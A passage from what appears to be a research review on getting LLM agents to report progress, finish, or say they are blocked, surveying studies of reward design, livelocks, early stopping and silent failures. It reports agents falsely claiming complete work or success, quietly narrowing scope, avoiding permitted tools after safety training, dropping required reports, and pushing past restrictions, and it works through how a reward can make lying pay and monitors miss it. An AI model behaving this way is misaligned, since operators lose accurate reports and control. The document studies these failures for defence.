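The gains on unseen patterns and new names suggest that the model learned something about following procedures and did not just memorise particular sequences. On the full benchmark, the untrained model kept cycling through its tools without making progress (a livelock), and training largely removed this behaviour.

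However, the fall from about 50 calls to 9 may also be partly due to runs that stopped too soon, since many correct runs need far more than nine calls. An agent that copies half the tables in the migration and then quits would also lower the average. The hardest workflow, which combines nested loops with branching, stayed at 0% accuracy after training.

I wouldn't put much weight on the size of these gains for an operator's purposes.

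The experiment used one small model and noiseless arithmetic tools, and the prompt spelled out each procedure. The model was also rewarded for the correct answer and the correct sequence, not just for following the temporal rules, so the results can't be attributed to those rules alone. A live migration has no known correct sequence to reward. The rules covered the order, number and arguments of calls, but none required the agent to check in, report an obstacle or hand the work back.

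Training with automata is less established for LLM agents than for simpler learners. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) translated rules written in finite-trace LTL into automata and trained navigation models, not language models, with a penalty for breaking the rules. Compliance improved, and the models earned about as much reward as before.

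*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained an LLM agent with a reward that depended on a hidden automaton, a setup closer to a reward machine. The agent learned the immediate task but not the running count that the reward also depended on, and over 300 rounds of training its reward never trended upward. The agent had to act without writing out any reasoning, so this is weak evidence about ordinary agents, which can keep a written list of what they still have to do.

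### Training that rewards only restraint

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a guardrail's verdicts to train the agent it guards. The guardrail is a program compiled from a written policy, such as a rule that a banking agent may pay only people the user has named or paid before. Yu let Qwen3-8B attempt tasks in which tool results contained malicious instructions, then replayed the runs through the guardrail. Yu then trained the model to prefer successful runs without violations over runs that ended in a forbidden call.

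On tasks held out from training, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. Task success rose slightly, from 35.5% to 39.9%. In a control experiment, the rejected runs were failures that contained no violation, and 31.9% of runs still had a violation after training. Most of the reduction in violations therefore came from the guardrail's verdicts.

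Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding the guarded tools. Permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. On travel tasks that required the agent to change something, success fell from 64% to zero.

The result was even clearer on τ²-bench's airline tasks, where the agent made no changes to the database in 60 conversations after preference training. It therefore made no prohibited changes, and it passed 31.7% of the tasks. The original model made about three changes per conversation, usually broke the policy, and passed 21.7%. The trained agent behaved much like the idle agent that passes airline tasks by leaving the database alone.

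Yu concludes that the training data must show each guarded action in both permitted and forbidden situations, because otherwise the model may learn to avoid the tool instead of the violation. But in the travel tasks, the agent stopped using the calendar tool even though the data contained 25 legitimate uses of it.

The best evidence on reporting comes from *Avalon-M1*, in which Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents. The agents shared a reward for the task's outcome and got no reward for reporting problems to outsiders. At ten points in training, the researchers ran the agents through each of three scenarios 30 times.

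- In the first, the agents could take control from a human committee. None ever did. At training step 50, every run included a report to an independent inspector, but from step 100 at most 7% of runs included a report to the inspector or a petition to the committee.
- In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. They kept refusing, but the share of runs with a report to the evaluation team fell from 77% to 20% by step 100, and to zero by step 186.
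- In the third, engineers had to sign a falsified safety report. At least 99% refused throughout. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to about 37%, recovered to 68% and ended at 53%.

After training, the agents still obeyed the prohibitions in all three scenarios, but in two of them they had almost stopped making the required reports. They still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, they considered alerting the evaluation team in their reasoning in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, long after they had almost stopped doing it.

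Zarov and colleagues suggest that the decline may be due to the missing reward for external reports, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. The recovery in the third scenario shows that the decline isn't inevitable.

Another of their scenarios produced a small case of indefinite deferral. Two members of an eight-person crew had to leave so that the air would last for the others. In two of the 30 runs at the end of training, the crew drew lots, but most of those chosen declined to go. One offered to leave if the group thought it should, and was still aboard when the air ran out on day seven.

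### Teaching an agent when to ask

An agent that is missing information can ask for it instead of guessing or stopping. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that existing training gives agents little guidance about when a question is necessary. A flat reward for asking would also encourage pointless questions.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead pays for what the answer contributes. A separate, fixed model estimates the probability of the correct final answer with and without the user's reply, and the question earns the logarithm of the ratio:

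`reward = log(probability with the reply / probability without it)`

Suppose the migration agent asks which of two servers is the new one, and the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The question earns a reward of log 4, about 1.39. If the agent asks "Shall I continue?" and the reply leaves the probability at 0.2, that question earns nothing. The calculation requires a known correct answer, which is available in a training set but not usually on a live job.

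*SpeakRL* (2025) avoids that requirement by having another LLM judge the quality of each question. The designer then has to trust the judge, and an agent may learn to write questions that merely look useful. Both methods train agents in conversations with a user who replies, but an agent working overnight also has to learn what to do when nobody answers.

### How a reward can pay for empty compliance

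AgentLTL's results show how an agent can satisfy a rule without serving the rule's purpose. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 software projects. A grounding rule required every file or function named in an answer to appear in a file the agent had read. The answer "I don't know" satisfies this rule because it names no files or functions.

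When a stricter prompt allowed the models to refuse, refusals made up 92% of the answers that passed the rule for Qwen3.5-397B, 71% for Gemma-4-31B and 16% for Qwen3.5-9B. The 92% figure is based on only about a dozen passing answers. The refusals followed the instructions, and an honest "I don't know" is better than an invented location. But a reward based on this rule alone would give a refusal the same score as a well-supported answer, and a refusal takes less work.

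The rule also accepts some wrong answers. An agent can open the wrong file, name that file as the answer and pass, because it read the file it named. About half of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were incorrect but passed the rule.

The migration agent could exploit its reports in a similar way. It could report "blocked" too early, report "still working" indefinitely, or narrow the job without saying so. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), agents had to reconcile a fixed set of orders and submit a report. An agent could leave some orders out of its scope and truthfully report that everything in scope was complete. A monitor that reads only the report is unlikely to detect the omission.

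Training may even favour a false report over an honest one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an evaluator who can't see all the work may prefer a report that says the work is complete to one that admits a gap. AgentLTL's answer reward has a mild form of this problem, because it gives 0.1 for a made-up number in the right format and nothing for a statement that the agent is stuck.

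A simple calculation shows what the designer has to balance. Let an honest "blocked" earn b, an undetected false "done" earn 1 and a detected one cost c. If the agent escapes detection with probability q, lying pays more when

`q − (1 − q)c > b`

With b = 0.3 and no penalty, lying increases the agent's expected reward if the checker misses more than 30% of false reports. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 65%.

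Raising b also discourages lying, but it makes giving up more attractive. Suppose an honest attempt has a 50% chance of success and takes effort equivalent to 0.1 of reward. It adds 0.5 × (1 − b) to the expected reward, which outweighs the effort at b = 0.3 (0.35) but not at b = 0.9 (0.05). *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards teach models to make unsupported claims and offers a way to check a reward before training, though its experiments use only small models and short tasks.

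### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix for a rule that is never triggered is to require the trigger as well. `F search ∧ G(search → F cite)` rules out an agent that never searches, but it also forces the agent to search when it doesn't need to. If each search also earns a reward, the agent may search too much. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) rewards the agent for some required tools only the first time it uses them correctly, which removes the reason to repeat them. Models still exploited the paper's detailed rewards.

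A better fix for reports is to reward evidence. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains agents in copies of office software and gives a bonus for checking the situation before a change and verifying the result afterwards. For the migration, a script could compare the two databases at every check-in and reward any increase in the share of verified rows over the previous maximum. If the share goes from 0 to 30%, falls to 20% after a rollback and then reaches 50%, the rewards at the three check-ins are 0.3, 0 and 0.2. Neither recopying the same table nor splitting the work into more check-ins raises the total.

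Rewarding countable progress requires a reliable script for each kind of job, and some useful work produces no countable progress. An agent that spends an hour finding out why a copy job fails would get no reward for reporting the cause. It would also have no reason to check in during a long copy unless the designer penalizes silence, and it could avoid that penalty by sending a message with no new content.

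"Blocked" is harder to verify, but in training the designer can create the obstacles. If the training environment takes the server down in 30% of runs and records which ones, a program can check whether each blocked report is true. The program can also require the agent to name the obstacle and include the error from its last attempt. Such an environment takes work to build, and an agent that learns to recognise staged failures may still misjudge a real server that is just slow.

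## Audits and field records: agents that loop, stop early or stay silent

An agent can fail a duty to act by looping endlessly, stopping before the required work is done, or not reporting that it failed. The migration agent might retry the same copy command until morning, or quit at two o'clock with half the tables copied. It might also write "migration complete" when half the tables are missing, so that the operator first learns of the problem from customers. One run can combine these failures, but they need different remedies: a limit on the loop, a check when the agent tries to stop, and a comparison of the report with the work.

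Researchers have looked for such failures in source code, in recorded test runs and in the logs of systems in daily use.

### Loops that only the model can end

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that are not guaranteed to end. Their main example is code in the bisheng project that passes requests to a Moonshot model. If the model's reply ended with a request for a web search, the code adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends only when the model replies without requesting a tool. If that never happens, the loop runs forever, and each pass sends a longer conversation and costs more. The code's `break` command exits only an inner loop.

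Models usually stop requesting searches after a while, so this code normally works. The programmer has, in effect, made a fairness assumption about the model.

Hou and colleagues' tool, IAL-Scan (for "infinite agentic loop"), looks for such code without running it.

1. It reads the Python source and lists the model calls, tool calls, loops, exits and limits, along with any stored data that grows from one pass to the next. It also has built-in descriptions of eight agent frameworks, because a framework can create a loop where the source contains no loop command. A developer might, for example, register a "plan" step that leads to a "check" step, which can lead back to "plan".
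2. It connects these items in a graph and finds the cycles. It keeps a cycle only if the agent can reach it and if repeating it can trigger costly calls or make the stored data grow.
3. It works out what decides whether the cycle continues, such as a counter, the model's output, a tool's result or an error.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.

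The last step takes more than searching for a setting such as `max_turns`. Suppose the migration agent may take ten turns, and an outer loop restarts it whenever a second agent rejects its work. Each restart gives the agent ten new turns, and nothing limits the number of restarts.

IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops. A language model narrowed these to 74, and the researchers read the code and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The six false alarms had limits set in places that are hard to trace, such as a framework's default settings. Of the confirmed loops, 17 were retries after an error, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

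One confirmed loop is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again, with no limit on reminders. Any program that prompts a silent agent for its report needs to limit how many times it does so.

Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed loop, but the true share could be higher. IAL-Scan's precision, the share of its alarms that were real, was 92%, but precision doesn't measure how many loops it missed. To look for missed loops, Hou and colleagues ran two other LLM-based methods on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found candidates. They reviewed the extra alarms and found seven more loops, but they didn't check the other 6,285 projects for misses. They also confirmed the loops by reading code, so the audit doesn't show how often any of them fails to stop in practice.

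IAL-Scan doesn't check for activity that merely makes no progress, because source code usually can't reveal it. A migration agent with a cap of 200 turns would pass the audit even if it spent all 200 copying and rolling back the same table. The cap also doesn't ensure that the agent produces its required report.

### Loops in recorded runs

The MAST taxonomy (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems into 14 types. Needless repetition of a step made up about 16% of the failures, not recognising when to stop about 12%, and stopping too early about 6%. The models in those runs are well out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

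*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) measured livelock directly, defining it as three identical tool calls in a row. In the main test, seven older models each tried four tasks once, and 9 of the 28 runs met this definition. Only one model looped on the single harmless task, calculating an average from a file. The experiment shows that such loops occur, but it had too few runs to give a useful estimate of how often.

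*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes a working platform whose agents write, test and repair software. In one run, an agent that was supposed to verify the others' work made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes, until a person killed the run. The platform had several safeguards that react to errors, but none triggered because every call succeeded.

The platform now has a safeguard that reacts to four identical calls, which would take less than a minute at that pace. But identical calls can be correct, as when an agent repeats a status request while waiting for a slow copy. Checking whether anything has changed is a better test. On this platform, rereading a file counts as progress only if its contents have changed since the last read.

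Measuring progress can go wrong too. The platform's stall detector compared reports from successive repair attempts. For one class of failure, it compared only the name of the failing check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. The detector therefore marked every such repair as stalled in its third round. One run had all six of its software components complete at one point but ended with three. The leading component had gone from a crash to five failing tests and then to two, and both needed only one missing table entry.

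A monitor on the migration could make the same mistake by counting finished tables. If one table holds most of the data, the count may not change for hours while the agent works properly. Counting verified rows would avoid the false alarm.

Shaikh and colleagues also recorded twelve incidents in which the platform's own safeguards blocked correct work. In the most wasteful, an agent spent 107 turns without getting a change accepted, because a restriction based on a wrong diagnosis kept it from reading the file that contained the defect. Agents on the platform can appeal against a safeguard, but in another incident the appeal process rejected three genuine quotations because it had looked for them in only one file. An agent that correctly reports being blocked therefore also needs a person or system that can accept the report.

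### Stopping before the work is done

An agent can also fail by stopping while it could still do the job. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) measured how often this happens on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. For each failed run, they looked for a change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. If they found one, they attributed the failure to a harmful action; otherwise they classed it as an omission, because the agent had stopped while it could still reach the goal.

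Of 596 failures, 66 contained a harmful change and 530 were omissions. A guardrail that blocks harmful changes would have prevented at most 11% of these failures.

That figure is a poor basis for generalising, because the agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small and old model that rarely succeeded at all. In the same paper, GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern on the newer τ²-bench, where 63% of its retail failures and 87% of its telecom failures contained a harmful change. The share also depends on the task. It was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail with Llama-3.1-8B.

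Many of the omissions also ended with the agent handing the customer over to a human. The benchmark counts these runs as failures, but the agent did tell someone that it was not going to finish. Under a duty to report "done or blocked", a handover could count as a blocked report if the obstacle was real. The study classifies failures by the state of the database, so its figures don't show how many of these runs would have broken that duty.

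Naagarajan and Streif also built a detector that compares the model's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of successful runs and 5% of all runs fail, only a quarter of its alarms are real. If 1% of runs fail, only 6% are. The detector could still help a person decide which runs to review first.

Much stronger models also leave work undone. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested twelve models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on five file-review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The files were small enough for every model to read in full. A file counted as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 68% of runs.

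Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and could communicate only by message. Lead agents often submitted the final result before the agents they had asked for help had replied, and this became more common as teams grew. In other runs, agents kept asking each other for information until the run ended with nothing submitted. According to the paper, current messaging systems can't distinguish a pending request from a deadlock, so an agent has little basis for deciding whether to wait.

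### Reports that hide the failure

The agents in the file reviews were instructed to describe what the review had covered, and they almost always delivered a report. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome for four of the models and for all twelve together.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
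| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

In 80% of the incomplete reviews, the agent misled the reader by either falsely claiming to have read everything or not saying that its review was incomplete. A monitor that only checks whether a report arrives would have accepted them all. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file.

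When the researchers required six of the models to divide the work among subagents, more runs covered every file, but the reports did not become more honest. With every model, the agents failed to disclose the gap in at least 83% of incomplete reviews.

Training on impossible tasks may not solve this problem. OpenAI reported reducing false claims by an earlier model, o3, by giving it such tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet 94% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading, and these reviews were tedious but possible to complete. An agent that has learned to report an obstacle hasn't necessarily learned to admit that it stopped without one, so a training environment that simulates server failures might not teach this either.

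The rates come from tasks designed to be demanding. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Customer-service agents make false claims too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench by agents based on eight families of models. In 36% the agent's last message claimed success, in 44% it admitted failure or handed the case over, and the rest were unclear. The false claims were concentrated in two of the three domains:

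- 45% of failures in airline tasks
- 47% in retail tasks
- 3% in telecom tasks

In telecom, the simulated customer can check the result independently. This suggests that an outside check discourages false claims, but telecom was the only domain with such a check, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

The same study includes clearer cases of missing reports. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as email and payments, agents are meant to record whether they succeeded. Advani set aside 3,120 runs in which the agent had stopped without recording anything. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success". This part of the study used much older models, including GPT-4o.

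False claims of success are hard to catch by reading the conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no LLM judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the judges. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Checking the database directly avoids the problem.

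Agents also falsely claim to be blocked. In one legal task that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, an agent said it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent on the team had the report, but the first had never asked for it. An outside observer couldn't tell from the message whether this was an honest mistake. A monitor would have to check what the agent had tried before saying it was blocked to expose the false claim.

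### Progress reports along the way

Most of this evidence concerns the final report. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) came closer to testing a check-in duty. Agents on τ²-bench were told to end every message to the customer with one of four tags showing the task's stage: the agent needed information, was ready to act, had made a change but still had work to do, or had finished. A program worked out the correct tag from the state of the system.

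Seven of the eleven setups that ran the full test included a tag at least 93% of the time. The other four did so at most 10% of the time, even though the instruction was explicit and a tag is a single word.

The models often included a tag that was wrong. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 12% of the time in between, when they mostly gave a stage that the task had already passed. After the researchers removed some formatting that GPT-6 Astra wrapped around its tags, it was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end, when it often described finished work as unfinished.

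These tags could mislead an operator who relied on them. A migration agent that reports "ready to start" may have been copying tables for hours, and one that reports "still working" may already have finished.

Wang and colleagues then tested models on scripted conversations to control exactly when a report was due. In the middle of a task, the main problem was that models left the report out or called the next tool when they should have reported, rather than that they used the wrong tags. After a task was finished and no further report was due, most setups sent another one at least 90% of the time. This suggests that agents may not reliably follow instructions to stay quiet when nothing has changed, such as those for Codex's Persistent mode, although the test covered only twelve short scenarios.

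It also matters who is there to notice a wrong report. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 23% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying it had succeeded when it hadn't. The overall rate of these objections fell over the period, but the share involving misreporting grew.

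These figures include only problems that a developer noticed and complained about in the conversation. They omit false reports that the developer believed and those that led the developer to fix the code without comment. The developers in these sessions were also mostly present and sending messages, whereas the operator of the migration is asleep.

### Sixty days of silence

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a continuously running personal assistant that has about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its results to its owner by chat. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that automated checks missed as they happened. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks, but a person looking at the output discovered about 70% of the failures.

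One agent's owner received nothing from it for 13 hours. The agent had finished a task and saved a note in `HEARTBEAT.md`, a filename reserved by the software that ran the agent. When that file had any content, the software instructed the model to send a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The model sent this acknowledgement in reply to every message from the owner, and another component deleted it before delivery.

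A monitor that read the agent's trace would have recorded a prompt reply each time. A duty to report is therefore best checked where the person receives the message. For the migration, a small program on the operator's phone could raise an alarm if no check-in arrives for thirty minutes.

Another failure was a daily job that never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. A job that doesn't start produces no errors or logs, so a search for errors misses it. A monitor could detect the missing job if it had a list of expected jobs and a deadline for each. The system now has a program that compares the planned jobs with the schedule.

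The 60-day failure was a backup that the operating system kept blocking. It took weeks to diagnose, partly because the operating system also denied access to the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. The system now explicitly labels denied access. An agent's status report could have the same fault if "no errors found" can also mean that the agent could not check.

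In one case, an encoding error made a series of requests fail, and the error messages ended up in the notes for a nightly summary. The model that wrote the summary turned them into an analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The system sent this to its owner on time, as an ordinary digest that hid the failure it should have reported.

Wu later reviewed 15 of the failures and concluded that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance. Checks added afterwards gave at least partial protection against a repeat of 13. This makes sense for checks that look for known faults. A general requirement that something arrive by a certain time doesn't depend on predicting the fault, so it could have caught some of these failures, such as the job that never ran, though it would not have caught the invented crisis.

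With records from one system, researchers can establish that a failure happens in practice and trace its cause in more detail than they could in a survey of many systems. The Agent Mesh team confirmed most of its diagnoses by undoing a fix and seeing the failure return, which is strong evidence about causes. But neither set of records shows how common a failure is elsewhere, and the people who built both systems also chose and diagnosed the incidents.

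Wu's figure of 70% needs particular care because the collection includes only failures that had already slipped past the automatic checks, which was bound to make those checks look poor. The owner was also unusually attentive and set aside half an hour a week to read the system's output. The collection omits any failure that was still silent when the study ended, so the system's longest silence may have exceeded 60 days.

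### When an agent won't stop

Making agents more persistent so that they don't give up early risks making them push past restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks sometimes did this where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

This is a real argument against a duty to finish, which an agent may be able to meet only by breaking a prohibition.

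A duty to report "done or blocked" avoids that conflict, because the agent can respect every restriction and say what stopped it. Earlier models that stopped and returned to the user could have met this duty if they explained why they stopped. Training should encourage persistence only in using permitted methods and in getting the report through.

The wording of the duty won't achieve this by itself if training rewards "done" much more than "blocked". The prohibition also needs separate enforcement, because an agent could break a restriction and then truthfully report that it had finished.

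An agent can also do harm by reporting "blocked" too early. If the migration agent stops at midnight over an expired password when it could have used a second permitted account, the operator loses a night's work. That is usually less of a setback than having to repair the damage from a bypassed restriction.

OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember made them behave better. Whenever the surrounding program refuses a tool call, it can help by reminding the agent of its duty to report, because the agent must then choose between looking for a workaround and reporting that it is blocked.
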